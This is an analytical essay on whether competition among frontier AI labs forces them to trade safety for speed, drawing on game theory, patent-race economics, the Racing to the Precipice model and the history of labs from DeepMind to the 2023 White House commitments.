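# The race among frontier AI labs and whether it is likely to ease

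## What the argument says and what it depends on

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the best capability reached so far. A model is the program behind a product such as ChatGPT. It learns from huge quantities of text and other data, and training it takes chips, data centres and electricity (together called compute) on a scale that few companies can pay for. In the United States, the frontier labs of December 2026 are Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which some news reports call SpaceXAI. In China they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, several of which publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run or adapt them. The category has no sharp boundary. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations,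 counts four top American companies and leaves out Meta. Whether a Chinese lab belongs on the list depends on how many months behind the best model still counts as close.

The frontier AI labs all compete, and the worry is that they are in a race and are taking less care in order to move faster. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company. Two inventors working towards the same patent are in a race, because the one who files a day late gets nothing. In ordinary competition, a latecomer can still win with a better product, as when a restaurant opens a year after its neighbour but serves better food.

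### Two claims

The argument is that so many labs are now near the front that none of them can risk slowing down, so the race will continue. This combines two claims that people usually present as one.

- The crowding claim: each additional frontier lab pushes the others to go faster or to spend less on safety.
- The persistence claim: this pressure will not ease over the next year or so.

The crowding claim can be true even if the persistence claim is false, and vice versa. A law that capped every lab's speed would end the race without removing any labs, so only the crowding claim would hold. If most of the labs dropped out, the last two could still race as hard as ever.

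Both claims depend on the same four conditions: a prize for being first, a real trade-off between speed and safety, a hazard that the labs share, and no means of binding rivals. These conditions must hold today for the crowding claim to be true, and must continue to hold for the persistence claim to be true. The crowding claim also requires a reason why a fifth or sixth lab would make things worse. Economists have found that whether it does depends on how the risk is divided among the labs.

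**First-mover advantage.** Askell and colleagues list the usual advantages of arriving first. A company can keep its methods secret, retain customers who find switching costly, and get to scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. They also concede that being first may bring no overall advantage. A latecomer can copy the leader's research, watch what customers buy before spending its own money, and wait to see what regulators do, and some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh the leader's. AI might be different because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If a better model speeds up work on the next one, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes recursive self-improvement as already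 starting across the industry. Even if the race has no finishing line, companies have a reason to hurry to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them are small.

**The trade-off.** Compute that a lab uses to serve customers or make models more capable is not available for making them safer. Testing also takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. The argument requires only that money spent on safety would buy more speed if spent on something else, so safety work can lose out even when it helps a lab go faster.

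Some forces push companies toward safety. Customers pay more for products that work, and accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI, partly because a customer cannot inspect a model and judge how safe it is. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that competition for recruits can also spread good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. His account deserves some discount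 because he is a chief executive describing his own company's good influence. In the same passage he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one whose decision caused it. A factory that dumps waste in a river will dump too much, because the damage falls on the people downstream. Gan (2026) applies this idea to the labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*: a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe.

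The labs have reason to regret racing only if unsafe development is hazardous, and someone who puts the risk near zero will see only fast innovation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows this with a game in which two players choose "safe" or "unsafe" development in each round. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn only 1, so without the risk, both do better by being unsafe. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe can each expect 68, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Both therefore do worse by being unsafe once the risk of losing everything passes about 13%. In this game, each player endangers only its own winnings. A catastrophe that hits everyone weakens the incentive to be careful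 further, because much of the benefit of one lab's caution goes to others.

**No means of binding rivals.** Any lab could slow down now, but *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the labs' proposals depend on others joining in and, to some extent, on regulation. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products raises legal problems, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Purely voluntary schemes have a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear operators' body for mutual inspection with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose real sanctions.

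### Two games, one payoff apart

Game theory helps explain how these conditions fit together. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player. No player could gain by changing only its own choice, so the equilibrium is stable even when it is bad for all of them.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the Rand Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. Here the players are two labs, and each either races or paces, which means it advances more slowly than it could but doesn't stop. The first number in each cell is what Lab A gets, and the second is what Lab B gets. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

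| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by pacing and 2 by racing. Lab A therefore does better by racing whatever Lab B does. The same is true for Lab B, so both race and get 2, when they could both have gotten 3 by pacing. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium. Promises to pace do not help, because a lab that fully believed its rival's promise would still do better by racing.

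With the other payoffs unchanged, the lab that races alone could get 2 instead of 4, for example if customers can easily switch to a later model or a regulator fines the lab.

| Assurance game (stag hunt) | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Lab A races** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B paces, Lab A now does best by pacing too, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium that needs no enforcement. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a lab that paces while its rival races gets only 1. Game theorists call this the assurance game, or the stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same change, and notes that some critics prefer the stag hunt as a model of cooperation because a true prisoner's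 dilemma has no solution.

In the second game, Lab A's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to pace. If it thinks the rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, so Lab A should pace when *p* is above one half. If the payoff for pacing alone falls from 1 to 0, the threshold rises to two thirds. Anything that makes a lab more confident that its rivals will pace, or that reduces its loss if they don't, can make pacing the better choice.

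### Which game the labs are in

Martin says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage, which describes an assurance game. Journalists usually call the race a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and Martin thinks the companies see it that way too. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a lab would keep racing even if it were sure its rival would slow down, and only a penalty or a binding rule would change that. Public statements cannot show which game the labs are in, because in either one a lab would rather have a rule that slowed everyone than a race in which nobody slowed down.

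Researchers also disagree on this point. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is an assurance game, because racing is so dangerous that each side would rather hold back if the other did. So which game fits depends partly on how dangerous racing is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of two firms. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind it studies, but higher risk makes restraint possible.

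Each lab acts on how much danger it believes there is, though, and the labs may disagree. One unworried lab is enough to make a worried one race. Suppose Lab A has the payoffs in the second table and Lab B, which is less worried, has those in the first. Lab B races whatever Lab A does. Lab A can see this, so it races too.

The simplest support for the crowding claim is a calculation. It assumes that a lab is 90% confident that each rival will show restraint, that the rivals decide independently, and that a single racer ruins the arrangement for everyone. The chance that restraint holds is then 90% with one rival, 73% with three, and 48% with seven, which is below the one-half threshold. But real labs watch and copy one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a small lab far behind the leaders might race without alarming the others. The calculation therefore shows how crowding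 could matter without establishing the size of the effect.

Repetition, by contrast, gives labs a reason to cooperate. Labs release one model after another, so a lab that stops cooperating today can expect its rivals to retaliate later, which makes doing so less attractive. Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt for this reason. They also note that if AI progress becomes fast enough, there may be no next round in which to retaliate. Recursive self-improvement would then both increase the reward for winning and weaken the threat of retaliation.

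### What easing would look like

The race can ease while training continues. Under Amodei's version of pacing, companies keep training but have adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Calls for restraint don't count as easing, because a lab can make them and continue at full speed. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Evidence of easing has to come from what the labs do, and there are five places to look for it.

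Longer gaps between frontier model releases are the easiest sign of a slowing race to see, and probably the easiest to misread. A lab may delay a release while its own researchers use the model to build the next one, so development can continue at the same pace internally. Longer testing is better evidence, especially if it starts before a lab uses the model internally, but outsiders can seldom check this without something like an employee's access.

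A smaller share of compute for capability research would be more direct, and Gan uses that share as his measure of a lab's speed. But a smaller share can still mean more research compute, because the total keeps growing. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a lab that halved its research share would be back to the same amount of research compute six months later. Halving the share from 50% to 25% stretches an 18-month period of rapid progress to only about 22 months.

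Binding limits on speed that apply to every lab would be the clearest sign that the race is easing. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not set such limits. As Gan points out, it has no penalties and leaves each lab free to choose its pace.

The last sign is fewer labs near the front, though the distance between them also matters. Askell and colleagues expect close front-runners to make cooperation harder, because a small gain in speed can change who leads. A lab a year ahead of five rivals has less reason to cut its testing short than either of two labs that are tied.

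## Models of races from patents to AI, 1979 to 2023

Economists studied how the number of competitors affects a race long before frontier AI labs existed. Their standard case was the patent race, which carries no risk of catastrophe, so these models cover only speed. Three Oxford researchers added safety to race models in 2013, and Gan builds his 2026 model on both lines of work.

### More rivals, earlier inventions

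Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each make a single payment for research at the start. A bigger payment gives a firm a better chance of success at every later moment, and the first to succeed takes a prize of fixed value. As more firms enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but the invention still arrives sooner. The expected wait is one divided by the sum of the firms' success rates, so two firms that each succeed at a rate of 10% a year would take five years on average, while five firms that have each cut back to 8% would take two and a half years.

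Whether a firm spends less when it has more rivals depends on how it pays for research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed Loury's model so that firms keep paying for research until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals, because the race is likely to end sooner and the firm has less to lose by hurrying. Frontier labs pay salaries and run chips month by month, so this version probably fits them better, although a data centre contracted years ahead is more like Loury's single payment.

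Loury also found that each firm invests more than would be best for society, because it considers how investing improves its own odds but not how it worsens everyone else's. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise concluded that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level, so research can be too fast even when it endangers nobody. They add that firms may take too little risk, but by risk they mean the chance that a research project fails, which hurts only the firm that tried it.

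Other assumptions give other answers. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, presents a model in which the total amount of research is the same however many firms there are, and is less than would be best for society. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed this literature and traced much of the disagreement to whether the winner can stop others from copying. Competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate if copying can be prevented and weakens it otherwise, since each extra firm then takes a share of what the inventor would have earned. This is a problem for the crowding claim as applied to AI, because the claim assumes that being first has a value that copying doesn't, and labs have often matched each other's advances within months.

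### The gap between leader and follower

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, past work gives a firm no advantage over its rivals, so no firm can pull ahead and the models hardly describe a race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let firms build up experience and assumed that the prize was too small to cover the costs of two firms that both competed to the end.

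A tiny head start can then be enough to win. A follower with no way to jump ahead can foresee that it will be the one to give up later, so it gives up now. A follower stays in if it might leapfrog the leader, for example by completing an early stage of the research first or by making progress that the leader sees only after a delay. The firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out once one is far enough in front. Labs that expect a market big enough for several winners would have less reason to drop out.

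Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied a race with two stages and found that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, similarly found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort increases as the gap narrows. On this account, a new lab makes the others hurry if it arrives close to the front, and may make no difference if it arrives far behind.

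Gilbert, though, describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in 2003 in which firms do not always compete hardest when they are level. A firm with a large stock of knowledge spends less, while its rival spends more to catch up. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* also found only limited support for Harris and Vickers in a laboratory test.

### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute asked what happens when a team can gain speed by giving up safety. The journal *AI and Society* published the paper in 2016.

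In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless of the safety levels the losers chose.

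The maximum *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the full gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams if *μ* is 1, but only a quarter of that gap if *μ* is 4.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply it to companies, which may mind losing less if winning brings only a small advantage.

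Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can stay behind and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and since it would then be the winner, it can expect just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*.

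So the teams undercut each other on safety until the leader's level falls to Δ/*e*, where the runner-up no longer gains by going lower. If Δ is at least *e*, the leader can take full precautions and still win.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the lead is 0.4. With enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. The runner-up expects 0.4 whether it stays behind (half of 0.8) or overtakes (0.8 − 0.4).

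If three more teams join, with capabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The team at 0.8 causes the whole increase. If the three newcomers had all been weaker than 0.5, the risk would have stayed at 20%. More teams raise the danger on average because they make a close second more likely. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

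The mechanism is different if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams then all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, however many rivals it has. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *es*, so the gain is *εes*/*μ*. The cut also adds danger if the team would have won anyway, which is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). An extra rival doesn't change the gain from cutting safety, but it reduces the expected loss, because each team is less likely to win and face the danger it created.

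Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. Weak teams then take risks, while strong ones are more careful. Their formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
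| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When every team's capability is public, adding teams always makes a disaster more likely. When no team's capability is known, every team takes full precautions until the number of teams passes *μ*/*e*, which is eight in the right-hand half of the table. Adding teams makes a disaster more likely only after that point.

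The exception is the middle row (*μ* = 4), where five teams are slightly safer than two because the strongest team wins and the strongest of five is seldom weak enough to gamble. With these numbers, the effect of going from two teams to five reverses when *μ* passes about 3.8.

According to the paper's abstract, the danger increases as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. The paper's results only partly support this. Complete ignorance is never worse than knowing some or all teams' capabilities, but teams that know their own capabilities can sometimes reduce the risk by learning their rivals' too. For two teams, this extra knowledge cuts the risk from 56% to 42% at *μ* = 1, but raises it from 4.7% to 12% at *μ* = 4. It never reduces the risk at the maximum enmity of 1.

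In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was in a state close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Labs now release models and publish test scores, so they know much more about where they stand, though less about their rivals' unreleased work. The bottom row is probably the best match today, and in that row an extra team always raises the average risk.

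The model is still very simple. It has a single winner and a single moment of danger, and the teams cannot choose to wait. It also leaves out the danger from every lab except the winner. If several labs can each cause a catastrophe, an extra lab adds risk that the model does not include.

### Changing the payoffs

The formula Δ/*e* implies that, for any given lead, safety rises as enmity falls. Bova and colleagues use this to analyse a windfall clause, under which each company promises to donate a large part of any enormous profits it makes from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's money goes to causes that the losers also value.

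In the five-team example, suppose that every team pledges half the prize and regards the donated money as only 20% as bad as a disaster. The formula then reduces enmity from 0.5 to about 0.28 of the remaining stakes, which raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Companies gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. The clause can also be written to take effect only once everyone has signed, so that no company gives money away alone. The money would be hard to collect, because a company that had won a prize this large might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

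In 2019, Askell and colleagues named five conditions that favour cooperation: high trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit if everyone does, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for one that exploits another's cooperation, and a bad outcome for all if nobody cooperates. These correspond to the five numbers that determine a lab's choice in a two-lab game, which are the probability that its rival will pace and the four payoffs. If both labs in the assurance game came to see mutual racing as worse, and its payoff dropped from 2 to 1.5, the confidence each needs that its rival will pace before it should do the same would fall from one half to one third.

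Governments can also change the payoffs through prices. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled companies that divide their spending between performance and safety. Among similar companies, more expensive compute improved safety only if performance grew faster with spending than safety did. A large enough subsidy to one company could make a disaster very unlikely. Subsidizing a much more cautious company usually improved safety, but subsidizing one that was only slightly more cautious than its rivals often reduced it. A government would therefore need to know a lot about the labs to choose which one to subsidize.

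### Races that unfold over time

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his colleagues modelled teams that copy what has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic model. Teams meet in pairs and work through a fixed number of steps towards a prize. Safe work is slower and costs more, while unsafe work risks a disaster that destroys the careless team's winnings.

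If unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize is close and large enough to outweigh everything else, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones when the risk of disaster is below 33%. They earn 1.5 times as much per step as the safe pair, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. But a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival does better by being unsafe until the risk reaches 78%, because it takes the whole prize whenever the rival is safe. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe habits spread even though all the teams would be better off without them, and Cimpeanu and colleagues see a need for safety rules in this range.

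If the prize is a long way off and teams care mainly about selling products in the meantime, they may be careful even when the risk is so low that faster work would leave them better off. More safety rules would then do harm. So the case for regulation depends on how close the labs think the prize is, as well as on how dangerous the work is.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then changed who competes with whom. Arranging the teams on a regular grid made almost no difference. Unsafe behaviour became much rarer when a few teams had many connections and most had few, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on those few. But the simulations had at least 100 teams. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and most of them compete directly, so there may be no large group of followers to influence.

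*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a race between two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can deploy a technology or wait to understand it better. Greater capability improves a state's odds of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well.

More enmity never reduces the danger in this model, in line with Armstrong and colleagues. The effect of the gap between leader and laggard depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard holds back, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it has no other way to win, and the risk *falls* if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner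 who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. A bigger lead is therefore not always safer, because a leader can slow down and the laggard, still behind, may cut corners anyway.

They also found that safety research can increase the total risk. If a technology is so dangerous that nobody deploys it, making it somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk.

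### Does the race exist only because people believe in it?

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (December 2022), the researcher Katja Grace objected to the habit of treating AI as an arms race. She argued that the payoffs might be nothing like those of a prisoner's dilemma. If an unsafe AI would probably destroy its builder along with everyone else, even a purely selfish lab would have reason to hold back rather than try to build one first.

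Armstrong and colleagues' model shows that teams may race even when a disaster would hurt them all. No team in it prefers a disaster to a rival's success, yet the five teams in the example face an 80% chance of disaster. But the model assumes that somebody builds the AI, and Grace's argument is partly about the option of not building it yet. The leader in the example can expect a payoff of only 0.2, and the others 0.1. If leaving things as they are were worth 0.3 to each team, all five would be better off if nobody built the AI.

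They might not manage it, because each has to guess what the others will do. Belief in an unworried rival can keep the rest racing even if no such rival exists. Stafford and colleagues recall that the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test, in July 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb. Germany had never come close to having one, and it had surrendered two months before the test.

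A race of this kind calls for a different remedy from a prisoner's dilemma. If false beliefs keep the labs racing, good evidence about their rivals' intentions could be enough to slow them down. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information does not apply here because it concerns capabilities, where a leader may cut corners after learning that its rival is close behind. If the leader instead learns that its rival is just as frightened, it may find that it can safely wait.

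## How a few labs became many, 2010 to 2024

Several frontier labs exist because their founders feared a less careful rival. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, hoping to build general intelligence and then use it to solve other problems. Legg already thought AI was the biggest risk of the century. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses. Those terms didn't reassure everyone, because one very rich company now owned the field's strongest research group.

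### Founders who trusted themselves more

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit. The two men announced OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI's origin went back to Google's co-founder Larry Page insulting him as a "specieist".

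OpenAI's founders thought more labs would make AI safer. In March 2016, co-founder Greg Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact checker, arguing that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep a bad one in check. This is close to the opposite of the crowding claim, but Brockman was concerned with a different danger, that one company would end up controlling AI alone. A second lab makes that less likely, though it can also make both labs hurry.

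Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who found that Amodei had written, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Amodei explains the founding more positively, saying he believed that a careful company could lower the risk from its rivals' AI as well as its own.

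Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and incorporated a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. That same month, he signed a public letter asking labs to pause. When he presented xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build a better AI.

The Chinese labs don't fit this pattern well. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek started in 2023, and Alibaba was already a large cloud company. Liang Wenfeng, the hedge-fund manager who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that China should contribute original ideas instead of always following. Meta had different motives. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that year that he didn't want the company's products to depend on a competitor's closed platform.

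The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each decided that somebody would build powerful AI anyway and that they would do it more responsibly than the people in front. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful. There is also a selection effect, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups each estimate whether starting a lab would do good, and their errors cancel out on average. The groups that go ahead will mostly be those that erred on the optimistic side, even if all ten are honest.

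### Why newcomers could catch up

In 2017, eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. All eight had left Google by the end of 2023, several to start companies of their own.

AI labs were competing for staff before OpenAI had anything to sell. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to his staff. The next day, OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding member's $175,000 salary. That was still far less than the roughly $1.25 million a year that Facebook had verbally offered one of them. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI recruited people partly by persuading them that they were joining the good side, which made them cheaper to hire.

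Newcomers could rent computers instead of building data centres. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of compute for $10 million. But donations could not cover later costs. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), and Musk told its leaders that they needed billions a year.

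The new labs got their billions largely from the companies they were supposed to counterbalance. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 Microsoft had put at least $13 billion into OpenAI, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google had agreed to invest $2 billion in Anthropic. Google was funding a direct competitor to its own lab, which makes more sense given that Google also rents out computers and Anthropic was a large customer.

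Open-weight releases helped the next group of labs. Meta let most businesses use the weights of its Llama 2 model from July 2023, and DeepSeek's first large language model, published six months later, largely followed the Llama design. Liang argued in his 2024 interview that secrecy gives a lab only a temporary advantage. If he is right, a lab that slows down can't count on keeping its lead.

### The promise to stop competing

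In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

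This promise could end a race between two labs, but in a race among six, OpenAI would join one rival and the combined project would still face four others.

The trigger is also harder to apply when there are many labs. If success means building AGI first, at most one lab can have a better-than-even chance. Five evenly matched labs would each have at most a 20% chance, so none would meet the condition even if AGI were a month away. If success just means building AGI within two years, several labs could meet the condition, and OpenAI would have to choose among them. OpenAI would also have to judge that a rival was careful and had good values. Its leading rivals include companies founded by people who had stopped trusting OpenAI, and it is hard to imagine either side judging the other that way.

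Microsoft's investment complicated the promise before most of those rivals existed. Farrow and Marantz report that when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei's first safety demand was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He told the reporters that this betrayed 80% of the Charter. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

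OpenAI was still citing the clause in February 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the reasons the company's incentives were sound. The campaign group Not For Private Gain found that the commitment survived OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company in 2025. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing instead that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the promise, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, though Farrow and Marantz suggest that it could have done so in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started".

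### What ChatGPT did to Google

Google had the methods and staff to release a chatbot before OpenAI did. It demonstrated one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but allowed only limited public testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later CNBC reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that Google had to be more cautious than a small start-up because a faulty product would damage its reputation more.

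That position lasted only weeks. On 21 December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved teams onto AI products. On 20 January 2023 the newspaper described internal plans to show more than 20 products that year, speed up reviews through a "green lane" and "recalibrate" the risk Google would accept in a release. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public on 21 March. In April, Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar" and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found it unready. The day after that report, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

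This is some of the best evidence for the crowding claim, because Google's staff, technology and reputation were much the same in January as in November, but it now had to compete with ChatGPT. But ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, which supplied most of its revenue, and a new lab that threatened nobody's income might not have produced a code red. Google also continued to test its products, so the reports show that it accepted more risk without abandoning safety work.

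### Early attempts at restraint

On 22 March 2023, the day after Bard opened, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand technology experts had signed by the time it began to attract attention, according to WNYC Studios' *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose one if the labs would not. No lab paused, and no government imposed a pause. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, so OpenAI was hardly complying with it. In May, Pichai announced that Google was training a new model, Gemini.

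At the White House's request, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised on 21 July 2023 to have insiders and outsiders test major new models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The promises didn't limit how fast the companies could move, and there were no penalties for breaking them. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later graded 16 companies that had signed, using what each had disclosed. The average score was a little above half, and 11 of the 16 scored zero for protecting weights. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't disclose, in which case outsiders couldn't tell whether they had kept the promise.

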